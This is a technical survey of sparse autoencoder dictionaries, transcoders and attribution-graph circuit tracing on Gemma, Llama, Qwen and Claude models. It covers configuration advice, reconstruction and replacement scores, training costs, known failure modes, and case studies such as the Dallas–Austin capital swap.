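Google DeepMind recommends the residual-stream SAEs for finding features connected with a behaviour, and the transcoders with the skip connection for circuit tracing. Unlike the residual stream, an MLP or attention output contains only one layer's contribution. If layer 10 writes *basketball* into the residual stream, a researcher who searches the MLP output of layer 30 may not find it. For the same reason, the MLP and attention SAEs are better for working out which layer added a concept.

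Reconstruction scores from different sites aren't comparable. Lieberum and colleagues found that the SAEs left a similar share of the variance unexplained at all three sites, but that replacing the residual stream with its reconstruction hurt the model's predictions more than doing the same at the other two sites. A single layer's output is a small part of the residual stream, so even a large error in it has a limited effect on the predictions.

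**Width.** As in Claude 3 Sonnet, narrow dictionaries miss specific concepts and wide ones split general concepts, but splitting can happen even at the smallest width. Chanin and colleagues found that a layer 0 dictionary with about 16,000 features (16k) had one feature for tokens starting with a capital L and another for a lowercase l. They detected such splits by training a simple classifier (a probe) on the single most useful feature and then on the best two. If accuracy jumps with the second feature, the concept is probably split between them. Wider dictionaries add fewer new concepts than their size suggests. Bussmann and colleagues cite a study that compared a dictionary with one twice its size and found that only a third of the larger one's features represented anything new.

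Google DeepMind suggests 262k features for most purposes, and its download page for one of the chat models, *gemma-scope-2-4b-it*, suggests 64k or 256k (256k and 262k are the same size counted differently). For circuit tracing, 16k requires less computation. A researcher who can't find a concept at 16k should try 262k before deciding that the model lacks it.

The advice on L0, the average number of active features per token, is less settled. Google DeepMind recommends "medium" dictionaries, with an L0 of 30 to 60. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that most published SAEs have too low an L0, and that this corrupts nearly all their features. They built artificial data from 50 known features, with 11 active at a time on average, and trained an SAE limited to 5. It blended features that tended to occur together, and its squared error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for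 a dictionary of the correct features under the same limit. Training for low error therefore favoured the wrong dictionary. In real SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, probes built on a few features worked best at an L0 of around 200.

That is well above Google DeepMind's recommendation, and Gemma Scope 2 only goes up to an L0 of about 150. The figures are hard to compare directly because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained their own SAEs on different models and without the Matryoshka method. The earlier absorption study found the cleanest first-letter features at an L0 of 25 to 50 in the first half of Gemma 2 2B and 50 to 100 in the second half. Features from low-L0 dictionaries missed many true cases, while those from high-L0 dictionaries produced more false positives. The best value probably depends on the layer and the concept. It makes sense to start with medium and repeat the analysis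 at the highest L0 available, especially if a feature seems to mix related concepts or steering with it has odd side effects.

Gemma Scope 2 offers the medium setting, along with its full range of widths and L0 values, at only four layers per model. For the 27B model, these are layers 16, 31, 40 and 53. The other layers have only widths of 16k and 262k features and target L0s of about 10 and 100. The sample code on the download page for the 4B chat model loads layer 12, which is not one of that model's four layers (9, 17, 22 and 29).

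Lieberum and colleagues tested whether SAEs trained on the base version of Gemma 2 9B also worked on the chat version's responses. These SAEs harmed the model's predictions only slightly more than SAEs trained on the chat model itself, though the gap in unexplained variance was larger. The researchers suggest that post-training mostly changes how strongly the model uses its existing features, and adds some chat-specific ones that matter little for predicting the next word. Those chat-specific features could be the ones needed to study refusals or the assistant's personality.

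The first Gemma Scope has chat SAEs for only three layers of the 9B model, and they were trained on ordinary documents wrapped in chat formatting. For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues adapted the base SAEs using real user prompts and Gemma's own answers, so researchers can compare the base and chat dictionaries directly to see what post-training changed. The chat dictionary is the right choice for studying the chat model. Higher reconstruction error on conversations than on plain text suggests that the researcher has picked the wrong dictionary.

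The language of the text matters too. The first collection did worst on a multilingual set of European Parliament proceedings, probably because its training text was mostly English.

### Checking that the dictionary works

Even a well-chosen dictionary can give bad results if its input activations are in the wrong form. Both Gemma Scope collections accept raw activations because their developers built the necessary scaling into the published parameters, but OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries need the user to centre and rescale each vector first. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that the training data for Gemma Scope, Gemma Scope 2 and Llama Scope left out the special tokens that mark the start and end of a text. Users should leave these tokens out too, since the dictionaries were not trained to reconstruct them.

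The same paper reports the reconstruction error of 44 published SAEs on Wikipedia text, which users can compare with their own results. For layer 6 of Gemma 2 2B, a 16k dictionary left 23% of the variance unexplained at an L0 of 38, and 19% at an L0 of 76. Someone who gets a much higher figure on similar text has probably loaded the dictionary incorrectly.

Neuronpedia, a website that hosts many of these dictionaries, lets researchers see the texts that activate a feature before they download anything. Its dictionary names are abbreviated. Neuronpedia's *26-GEMMASCOPE-2-TRANSCODER-262K*, for example, is the page for a transcoder at layer 26 of the Gemma 3 4B chat model. The file name adds "l0_small" for the low-L0 version and "affine" for the skip connection. Neuronpedia's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) also has a demonstration of safety-relevant features in the 27B chat model.

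### A result on GPT-2 that did not hold on Gemma 2

In early 2024, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda compared transcoders with SAEs trained on MLP outputs in GPT-2 small, and the transcoders did well. This was encouraging because a transcoder must predict the MLP's output from its input, which is harder than reconstructing an output it is given, as an SAE does.

Lieberum and colleagues, with Nanda again among them, trained transcoders on Gemma 2 2B and got the opposite result. At the same L0, replacing an MLP with a transcoder harmed the model's predictions more than replacing its output with an SAE's reconstruction. They offer four possible reasons:

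- Transcoders may not scale as well as SAEs to larger or more modern models. Gemma 2's MLPs, for instance, have a gating mechanism that GPT-2's lack.
- JumpReLU may improve SAEs more than it improves transcoders.
- There may be an error in the code, either in their transcoders or in the SAEs of the GPT-2 study.
- Other training details may have favoured SAEs. The GPT-2 study used a low learning rate and none of the usual methods for preventing dead features, so its SAEs may have been weaker than they could have been.

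The researchers did not find out which explanation was right, even though both models were open and one researcher worked on both studies. Only the first explanation is about the models, and the other three are about how researchers built the tools. Porting from a proprietary model with undisclosed training details leaves even more possible explanations.

Google DeepMind continued to work on transcoders despite this result. McDougall and colleagues found that the skip connection reduced reconstruction error at a given L0, and they trained transcoders for all the Gemma 3 models. Users should still measure how much a transcoder changes the predictions of the model they are studying.

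### Dictionaries for other open models

Several groups have published dictionaries for Llama and Qwen. The largest collections compare with Google DeepMind's as follows:

| Collection | Models | Sites | Features per dictionary | Model version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 2B, 9B, part of 27B | all three; transcoders for 2B | 16k to 1M | mostly base |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | all three; transcoders | 16k to 1M | base and chat |
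| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B | all three; transcoders | 32k or 128k | base |
| Qwen-Scope | seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | residual stream | 32k to 128k | base, except Qwen3.5-27B |

Llama Scope (He et al., 2024) trained its dictionaries on SlimPajama, a public text dataset, so other researchers can check which concepts the training data contained. Google DeepMind and Alibaba trained their dictionaries on private data.

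Alibaba, the developer of Qwen, also made *Qwen-Scope* (2026). It provides SAEs for every layer, which use TopK to keep exactly 50 or 100 features active per token. Two of the models it covers are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Alibaba filtered out unusually large activations but did not state the cut-off, so outsiders can't reproduce its error measurements exactly. Neuronpedia's *Qwen Scope* lets visitors browse the features but not run new text through them.

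Most of these dictionaries are for base models, but *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) provides SAEs for the chat versions of Qwen3. These SAEs cover all three sites and were trained on public text. The interpretability company Goodfire has published a dictionary for the chat version of the much larger Llama 3.3 70B, but it covers only one layer.

Newer models may have only specialised dictionaries, or none. Google's documentation offers Gemma Scope for Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, so anyone studying Gemma 4 needs a dictionary from another source. *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)* covers all 64 layers of Qwen3.8-27B, but each SAE was trained on only 110 million tokens of programming text, less than a thirtieth of the amount used for the smallest Gemma Scope dictionaries. Its developer reports that an earlier version, trained on 50 million tokens,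 reconstructs the model's written reasoning better than the final one does. The suite would be a poor choice for studying anything except code.

### Why Google DeepMind released more dictionaries

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already deprioritised fundamental SAE research by the time it published Gemma Scope 2, partly because plain probes had beaten SAEs in its own tests. McDougall and colleagues write that they are "less excited" about inventing new SAE designs, and they are more interested in using existing ones to analyse large circuits and debug strange behaviour in real models.

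Releasing a large collection fits that view. Improving SAEs further may not be worth the team's time, but existing SAEs can still help people form hypotheses about a model, and few outside groups could pay for a full set. The team also says that good outside research using the first collection encouraged it to produce a second.

The models in these collections are far smaller than today's largest. Most have no more than about 30 billion parameters, though Goodfire covered a single layer of a 70-billion-parameter model. Developers of frontier models rarely disclose their size, but the open-weight DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters, about 25 times as many as Gemma 3 27B. Gemma 3 dates from March 2025, so it is also much less capable than current proprietary models. Researchers can use its dictionaries to study how a chat model refuses a request or recalls a fact, but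 not to study behaviour that appears only in more capable models.

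## Rebuilding Anthropic's circuit tracing on open models

A dictionary shows which features are active on a token, but not how one feature leads to another or to the model's answer. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) introduced attribution graphs, which show these connections for a single prompt. They developed the method on an 18-layer research model and Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model. Outsiders can't download either model, but Anthropic released code for open models two months after the paper, and several other groups have written their own versions.

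### Replacing the MLP layers

Most of the difficulty in tracing a transformer's steps comes from the MLP layers, whose neurons have mixed meanings and respond nonlinearly to their inputs. Ameisen and colleagues therefore trained a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) to imitate all the MLP layers at once. At each layer ℓ, it computes feature strengths from the residual stream:

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(E(ℓ) x(ℓ))

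It then predicts the layer's MLP output from the features of this layer and all earlier ones:

ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) a(1) + D(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

Here x(ℓ) is the residual stream, E(ℓ) is the encoder matrix, and D(k→ℓ) is the decoder matrix that maps the features of layer k to the output of layer ℓ. A per-layer transcoder (PLT) has only the last term, D(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ).

The training loss adds up the squared errors of all the layers and a sparsity penalty:

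loss = sum over layers of ‖ŷ(ℓ) − y(ℓ)‖² + λ × sum over features of tanh(c ‖dᵢ‖ aᵢ)

The true MLP output is y(ℓ), and dᵢ is the concatenation of all the directions that feature i writes. The tanh function rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so a very strong feature adds hardly more to the penalty than a fairly strong one. The penalty is therefore close to a count of active features.

The largest CLT for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest CLT for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token, but its reconstruction error was higher, at 21.7%.

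Ameisen and colleagues replace every MLP output with the CLT's prediction and call the result the replacement model. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test was demanding because they excluded prompts that the original model got wrong or answered with more than 80% confidence. Still, a copy that disagrees half the time is a poor guide to the original, partly because errors in one layer feed into the next.

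For each prompt they study, they therefore build a corrected copy, the local replacement model. They run the original model on the prompt and record the factors that normalise the vectors before each layer and the attention patterns, which determine how much each token position takes from the others. The copy reuses these values instead of recomputing them. Then, for each layer and token, they add an error node equal to the exact difference between the true MLP output and the CLT's prediction.

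The corrected copy reproduces every activation and output of the original model on that prompt. A badly trained CLT would also give an exact match, only with larger error nodes, so the match isn't evidence that the features are right.

### Drawing and pruning the graph

With attention and normalisation fixed, each feature affects later features in a linear way. The graph has nodes for the input tokens, the active features, the errors and the most likely output tokens. An edge from a source s to a target t has the weight

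A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is the strength of the source feature. For a CLT feature, w is a sum over every layer ℓ that the source writes to before the target reads:

w(s→t) = sum over ℓ of d(s,ℓ) · J(ℓ→t) e(t)

The source writes the direction d(s,ℓ) at layer ℓ, and the target's encoder reads the direction e(t). The matrix J describes how a change to the residual stream at the source's position reaches the target, either directly or through the fixed attention. With PLTs the sum has only one term. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses that version to trace how the chat version of Gemma 3 4B processes images and text.

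Suppose, with invented numbers, that a "say Austin" feature has these incoming edges:

| Source | Strength × weight | Edge |
|---|---|---|
| *Texas* | 5 × 0.8 | 4.0 |
| *say a capital* | 4 × 0.5 | 2.0 |
| *Dallas* | 2 × 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Error nodes | | 1.5 |
| Everything else | | −0.5 |

They add up to 8, which is exactly the score the feature's encoder computes before applying the threshold. Half of that score comes from *Texas*, and the graph can't explain the 1.5 from error nodes.

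The program finds all the edges into a node with one backward pass through the model, so the cost grows with the number of active features. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To prune them, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges so that those entering each node add up to 1. If A is the matrix of rescaled edges, the influence of every node on every other through paths of any length is

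B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

Pruning keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges that account for 98% of the influence in the remaining graph. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges.

The same matrix gives the replacement score, the share of influence on an output that comes from input tokens rather than error nodes. If 80% of the influence on an output comes from a "say Austin" feature and 20% from an error node, and the feature gets 75% of its influence from input tokens and 25% from errors, the score is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. The completeness score is more lenient, because an important node whose immediate inputs are mostly known raises it even if an error node interrupts the path further back.

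On a prompt ending "Examiner interviews are available via", the 18-layer model's CLT had a replacement score of 0.61, compared with 0.37 for PLTs with the same number of features. The completeness scores were almost equal, at 0.80 and 0.78. With PLTs, each step looked nearly as well explained, but the chains had more steps at which the explanation could fail.

### Grouping features and testing the graph

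A pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes. Researchers read the texts that activate each feature, label it, and group features that play the same role. For the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", three features responded to "digital" in different spellings and contexts. Only the word's first letter mattered here, so Ameisen and colleagues grouped the three features into one unit, called a supernode. They tried to automate the grouping, but no method worked across all their cases.

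The finished graph is a hypothesis about the original model, which may work differently from its replacement. Anthropic's researchers test it by changing a group of features in the original and checking whether later features and the output respond as predicted. They usually set the group to a negative multiple of its normal strength, because setting it to zero often has too little effect. A feature in a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) writes to many layers, so adding its direction at each one would count its effect more than once. To avoid this, they use constrained patching, in which they compute the changed MLP outputs for a range of layers in advance, hold them fixed, and let the model run normally after that range.

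Part of such a test is bound to succeed, because the direct effect of one feature on the next follows from the same weights that produced the edge. The later effects, especially on the model's output, are the informative part. Across 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between a feature's influence on another in the graph and the actual effect of removing it. In a more general comparison, the local replacement model and the original responded similarly one layer after a change, but the differences grew quickly over later layers.

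In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Haiku. They estimate that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published cases come from that quarter.

### circuit-tracer, the open version

Two participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, wrote the open version with guidance from two of the original researchers. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (May 2025) announced it with support for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes the finished library. A user names a model, a set of transcoders and a prompt, and the library computes the graph, prunes it, displays it in Anthropic's interface and runs the interventions.

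The equations carried over unchanged, but Haiku's cross-layer transcoder (CLT) could not be used on another model. The quickest solution was to use existing transcoders. For Gemma, the first release used the per-layer transcoders (PLTs) from Gemma Scope, although they had performed poorly against SAEs in Google DeepMind's tests. Hanna and colleagues later trained two CLTs for Gemma 2 2B, with 426,000 and 2.5 million features, and one for Llama.

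The library runs on a single graphics processor, although a set of transcoders is often much larger than the model it explains. It does this by keeping the decoders on disk and loading them only when it needs them. About 15 GB of graphics memory is enough for Gemma 2 2B. Hanna and colleagues tested models of up to 14 billion parameters, whereas earlier open-source tools of this kind had stopped at 2 billion. The list of ready-made transcoders has since grown, and PyPI's *circuit-tracer* page gives the following:

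| Model | PLTs | CLTs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | from Gemma Scope | 426,000 or 2.5 million features |
| Llama 3.2 1B | yes | 524,000 features |
| Qwen3, 0.6B to 14B | yes | none |
| Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | base and chat | none |
| GPT-OSS 20B (OpenAI's open-weight model) | none | yes |

Gemma 3 needs an alternative backend that is slower and still experimental.

Users can make attribution graphs on Neuronpedia without installing anything. They had generated almost 5,000 by mid-June 2025, according to Lin (2025), in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*. Neuronpedia labels the features automatically, but Lin found that the usual labelling method often failed to identify features that produce a particular next word. For example, it labelled one Gemma feature "citation numbers". The tokens immediately after the feature was active were all 8s, and when the labelling model was also given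 those tokens, the label became "say 8". Such features matter in attribution graphs because they are often the last step before the output.

The library's default settings are worth checking before repeating one of the Haiku experiments. The pruning thresholds are the same as Anthropic's, but the intervention method is different. By default, the library recalculates the features within the chosen range of layers after each change, though constrained patching is available as an option. Ameisen and colleagues considered recalculation but judged it less suitable for testing a graph, because errors build up as the program repeatedly encodes and decodes the features.

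### Dallas, Texas and Austin in Haiku and Gemma

For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Haiku answers "Austin". Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues found evidence that it both identifies the state and then its capital, and uses a memorised link between Dallas and Austin. In the graph, *Dallas* features activate *Texas* features, which combine with *say a capital* features to promote "Austin". The graph also has direct positive edges from *Dallas* to "Austin".

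The interventions supported the two-step path. Inhibiting *Dallas* weakened *Texas* but hardly affected *say a capital*, and Haiku named other state capitals. Inhibiting *say a capital* left *Texas* active, but Haiku no longer answered with a capital. The researchers then took the *California* features from a graph for the same prompt with Oakland instead of Dallas. When they suppressed *Texas* and activated *California* in the original prompt, Haiku answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked for places that aren't US states, though some needed stronger interventions.

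Gemma 2 2B is a much weaker model, but it also takes the intermediate step of identifying Texas. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues made a graph for the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in". *Texas* features became active first, followed by *say Austin* features, and shortcut paths also led directly from Dallas to Austin. Hanna and colleagues published a graph for Haiku's wording of the prompt. Its *Texas* group consists of six features at the word "Dallas", spread from layer 4 to layer 20. Another group, at the last word, promotes the names of capital cities.

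Hanna and colleagues then repeated the California swap on Gemma with their 2.5-million-feature CLT. They multiplied the *Texas* features by −4 and set the *California* features to 10 times the strength they had on the Oakland prompt, using layers 16 to 21. These are the model's most likely next words before and after:

| Before | Probability | After | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austin | 44.1% | Sacramento | 30.3% |
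| not | 7.7% | San | 11.2% |
| the | 5.3% | Austin | 8.7% |
| Texas | 4.1% | not | 7.7% |
| Fort | 3.6% | the | 4.1% |

This is good evidence that Gemma uses a representation of the state to choose the capital, since the swap moved the answer to a specific city that the prompt never mentions. But the swap has to be strong, and "Austin" keeps a probability of 8.7%. Some of that probability may come from the shortcut, which the swap leaves in place, though *Texas* features that the CLT failed to learn could have the same effect.

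Hanna and colleagues also used the library to reproduce a result about languages. Given "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al" (Spanish for "Fact: Michael Jordan plays"), Gemma normally continues with "baloncesto en la NBA" ("basketball in the NBA"), and it has separate features for basketball and for Spanish. When the researchers set the Spanish features to −2 times their usual strength throughout the text, the continuation switched to English but was still about basketball.

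Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that graphs on open models have reproduced many of the Haiku findings and are generally sensible, though some parts are uninterpretable or missing. They don't estimate how often a graph is satisfying, so the rate can't be compared with Haiku's one in four. They also note that small models tend to have less interesting behaviour to explain.

### Versions from other groups

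EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, wrote its own graph library, Attribute, which also supports CLTs. Goodfire built a version for internal use and tried it on a known mechanism in GPT-2. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", the model should continue with a number above 11. The CLT quickly gave readable features that helped the model do this. One, active only when the year ended in a number close to 11, suppressed smaller numbers and promoted larger ones. Another promoted even numbers after odd ones, which has no obvious use in this task.

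Goodfire's results differed somewhat from those of an earlier study of the same mechanism in the same model, which didn't use transcoders. Goodfire's features were active on a much narrower range of inputs, which its researchers think is probably a result of how sparse transcoders are trained. If so, a difference between a Claude graph and a Gemma graph might also come from the transcoders rather than the models.

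*CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit et al., 2026) combines the previously separate steps in one open library that trains a CLT, labels its features and passes it to circuit-tracer to compute the graphs. On GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, its CLTs explained about 70–80% of the variance, with replacement scores of around 0.8. Anthropic's 18-layer example had a replacement score of 0.61, but the models and prompts were different, so the higher scores don't mean that the open CLTs are better.

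### CLTs against PLTs

In August 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues compared per-layer transcoders (PLTs) with cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) on GPT-2 small, with a smaller set of results for Llama 3.2 1B. They gave the PLTs 131,072 features per layer and the CLTs 32,768. These sizes give the two designs about the same number of parameters on GPT-2 small's 12 layers. The CLT has 12 encoder and 78 decoder matrices, or 90 × 32,768 ≈ 2.9 million feature directions, and the PLTs have 12 of each, or 24 × 131,072 ≈ 3.1 million. The CLTs still had better replacement scores when the number of active features per token was in the hundreds or below. The PLTs' scores were "not dramatically worse", which is reassuring for people who use PLTs because their model has no trained CLT.

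CLTs also make graphs easier to read. In PLT graphs, the same concept often appears repeatedly as successive layers amplify it. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a path through seven *Copenhagen* features in the PLT graph for the 18-layer model. In the CLT graph, first-layer features replaced all seven.

**Activation functions.** JumpReLU gave the best CLTs on GPT-2, but ReLU and TopK were close, and TopK needed less tuning. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that JumpReLU did much worse than TopK on the larger Qwen3-8B. The JumpReLU CLT left 32.2% of the variance unexplained with 452 active features per token, and 41% of its features were dead. An ordinary TopK CLT, with 10 active features in each of the 36 layers, left 27.6% unexplained, and only 3% of its features were dead. The paper's own method keeps the same total of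 360 active features but lets the number vary by layer. It used about 14 in the hardest middle layer and fewer than one in the last, which lowered the unexplained variance slightly, to 27.1%.

The disagreement may be due to tuning. Zhuo and colleagues used a different sparsity penalty from Anthropic's and never got their JumpReLU version down to the intended number of active features. They also report that it was sensitive to the penalty's strength. A group with limited compute has good reason to start with TopK, since each failed attempt at tuning a CLT uses a lot of compute.

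**Skip connections.** PLTs with a skip connection reconstructed activations more accurately, but their replacement scores on GPT-2 were generally no better and often worse. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the skip connection passes on errors from earlier layers. Reconstruction accuracy includes everything the skip connection contributes, whereas the replacement score counts only what comes from features. On Llama, skip connections helped a little overall. The comparison did not include Gemma 3, for which Google DeepMind recommends the skip version, so the replacement score is worth computing there with and without skip connections.

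**Fine-tuning.** The group also fine-tuned a trained set of skip PLTs so that GPT-2, with all its MLPs replaced, would predict the same next words as the original. The KL divergence between the two models' predictions fell from 0.33 to 0.20, which means the replacement imitated GPT-2's output more closely. But the replacement score also fell, from 0.723 to 0.705, because the graphs traced slightly less of that output back to the prompt. The group dropped the idea, though they thought a different balance between the training goals might work. Draye and colleagues tried to train for the replacement score directly and found the results unstable.

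**Sparsity.** A researcher can get a small graph by training a very sparse transcoder or by pruning more heavily afterwards. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues compared combinations of the two on GPT-2 and found that neither extreme worked well. They recommend training with 5 to 10 times as many active features per token as the pruned graph should have, so a target of about 20 means training with an L0 of 100 to 200.

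### What training costs

A CLT needs a separate decoder matrix for every pair of layers in which the first can write to the second. In a model with 26 layers, such as Gemma 2 2B, features in layer 1 write to 26 layers, those in layer 2 to 25, and so on:

26 + 25 + … + 1 = 26 × 27 / 2 = 351 decoder matrices,

compared with 26 for PLTs. The smaller of the two Gemma CLTs has 16,384 features per layer, and Gemma's residual stream has 2,304 numbers, so each matrix has about 38 million parameters. The CLT's decoders have 13 billion parameters in total, five times as many as the model itself. PLTs with the same number of features would need 1 billion.

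Ameisen and colleagues estimated the compute needed to train CLTs for Gemma 2 on Nvidia's H100 processors. A CLT with 2 million features, trained on a billion tokens, would take about 210 processor-hours for the 2B model. For the 9B model, 5 million features and 3 billion tokens would take about 3,844 processor-hours. They argue that CLTs still use compute at least as efficiently as PLTs, because a CLT needs far fewer features to reach the same quality.

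Storage can be a bigger obstacle. Training a CLT requires the input and output of every MLP layer for every token. Llama 3.2 1B has 16 layers and vectors of 2,048 numbers, each taking 2 bytes, so a billion tokens need

1,000,000,000 × 16 layers × 2 vectors × 2,048 numbers × 2 bytes ≈ 131 terabytes.

The main reason to store all the activations is to shuffle the tokens, so that each training step uses a mixture of texts. Ameisen and colleagues found that results were significantly worse without shuffling. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the original study, found that training without shuffling was less stable but that the final quality was little affected. They suggest that most researchers keep only a buffer of a million or more tokens and refill it during training. EleutherAI's training code stores no activations and computes them as needed.

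Draye and colleagues kept the stored activations but compressed them by rounding each number to 8 bits. This added an error of 12.5% and let the Llama activations for 300 million tokens fit into about 4 terabytes. Training a CLT with about a million features on these activations took 17 hours on eight H100s, or 136 GPU-hours. The resources needed rise steeply with model depth. Zhuo and colleagues trained a CLT on Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, so it needs 666 decoder matrices. They made each training step 2.9 times faster by computing only with the active features, and they released the weights.

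### When a graph fails

The easiest failure to notice is a graph dominated by error nodes. These nodes have strong edges to other nodes but no incoming edges, so the graph can't be traced back past them. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, Haiku refused a misspelled, erratically capitalized request for malware. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph did not show what had triggered the refusal. The CLT had probably seen little text like this in training. On an open model, a low replacement score suggests the same problem, and a larger or better-matched transcoder may fix it.

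A graph can also have few errors and still fail to explain the output, because the important step took place in the attention layers. For example, given the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally", and its graph has edges from the earlier "Sally" to the output. The model attended to that word because it came after "Aunt", but the graph can't show this, since it takes the attention pattern as given. Similarly, when Haiku picked option B for the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed that it had copied the letter from the correct option, but not how it had identified 1945 as correct. The replacement score doesn't reflect these gaps, because fixed attention doesn't count as an error. A graph that leads straight from a word in the prompt to the same word in the answer may be missing a step of this kind.

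Some newer tools are meant to fill this gap. In 2026, Neuronpedia added graphs from the OpenMOSS project that also trace what determines where a model attends.

Graphs also leave out inactive features, even when their inactivity matters. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default, and a familiar name suppresses them. Ameisen and colleagues had to compare prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin" to find these features.

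CLTs can make a path look shorter than it is in the model. In the Copenhagen example, the PLT graph showed *Copenhagen* and *Denmark* features reinforcing each other over several layers. The CLT graph hid this exchange, and Ameisen and colleagues accept that this would make the graph unfaithful if the exchange really happens in the model. Zhuo and colleagues, citing work by Lange and others, point out that an early CLT feature can write to all later layers with little extra penalty, so training can favor such features. A direct edge from *Dallas* to "Austin" in a CLT graph is therefore weak evidence of a shortcut in the model. Making the same graph with PLTs is a useful check.

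## Bringing methods and findings from open models into proprietary ones

Anthropic built circuit tracing, which it released publicly in 2025, partly on research into small open models. AI developers can run any published method on their own models, but they seldom repeat the original experiment exactly, so it is often hard to tell whether the proprietary model gave the same result.

### Transcoders: from Anthropic to GPT-2 and back

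Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), part of a series of informal research notes, describes an early form of the transcoder. The researchers trained sparse networks to predict activations at one point in a model from those at an earlier point. One version predicted an MLP layer's output from the residual stream just before the layer. Its features were interpretable, but the researchers couldn't yet say whether they were better or worse than those of an ordinary SAE. They saw the main benefit in circuit analysis, because such features read from and write to the residual stream, which makes the connection between two of them easy to calculate.

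A conversation with one of the four, Joshua Batson, prompted outside researchers to test the idea on open models. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) trained transcoders on GPT-2 small and two Pythia models, the larger with 1.4 billion parameters. They examined 50 transcoder features and 50 SAE features from one layer of Pythia-410M without knowing which were which, and found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features.

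The main attraction was that part of each connection is the same for every text. As in the attribution graphs, an earlier feature's contribution to a later one is the earlier feature's strength on the prompt times a weight. For two features at the same token, the direct weight depends only on the direction the earlier feature writes and the direction the later feature's encoder reads, so a researcher can calculate it from the transcoders without running the model.

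The connection between two SAE features changes with the prompt, because a nonlinear MLP layer lies between them. If a test on one prompt shows that a feature for Polish surnames activates a later feature, we still don't know whether English surnames would do the same, or whether Polish surnames always have this effect. Transcoder features are connected by a fixed weight, which helps answer both questions.

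Dunefsky and colleagues tested how much the fixed connections could reveal on their own. They picked random features in the ninth layer of GPT-2 small and tried to interpret them without reading any text that activated them. One feature's connections led back to semicolons, years, surnames and an opening bracket, so the researchers guessed that it was active on semicolons inside academic citations. When they then read the texts that activated it, they found examples such as "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

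Anthropic then brought the method back to its own models. Ameisen and colleagues write that the core logic of their attribution graphs is "essentially the same" as that of the GPT-2 study, extended to cross-layer transcoders. Dunefsky and colleagues worked backwards from one feature and kept only the most important inputs at each step. Ameisen and colleagues instead calculate the full graph and then prune it, which lets them keep a node that has a small direct effect but matters through longer paths.

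The fixed connections were less useful at Anthropic, where Ameisen and colleagues found they were often harder to interpret than the graph for a single prompt because of interference. Two features can have a large weight between them by accident, and that weight rarely affects the model if the two are hardly ever active together. They did successfully use the fixed connections to study the addition of small numbers.

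The connections may have been harder to read for reasons that have little to do with Claude. Anthropic's transcoders had up to 30 million features, so far more pairs of features could be connected by accident. Dunefsky and colleagues also usually started from a prompt on which the feature was active, and traced it back to first-layer features that respond to single tokens. Training transcoders of several sizes on an open model could test whether size makes the connections harder to read.

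Anthropic took the JumpReLU activation function from Google DeepMind's work on Gemma 2 and used it in its own cross-layer transcoders with a different sparsity penalty. The published comparisons of activation functions, such as the one by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues on GPT-2, use open models, so they don't measure how much the change improved Claude's attribution graphs.

### Recognising a familiar name

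When asked about an invented person, a language model can answer that it doesn't know the person or make something up. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used the Gemma Scope dictionaries to look for the features behind this difference in Gemma 2. They asked the model about players, films, cities and songs, and sorted the names by whether it had correct facts about them. Then they searched for features that separated the two groups in all four categories.

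Some features were active on known names and others on unknown ones, most clearly in the middle layers. Steering showed that these features affected behaviour. Strengthening an "unknown" feature in the chat model made it decline to answer questions about known people, while strengthening a "known" feature led it to make up facts about unknown people. The dictionaries came from the base model, which suggests that chat training reused an existing distinction between known and unknown names.

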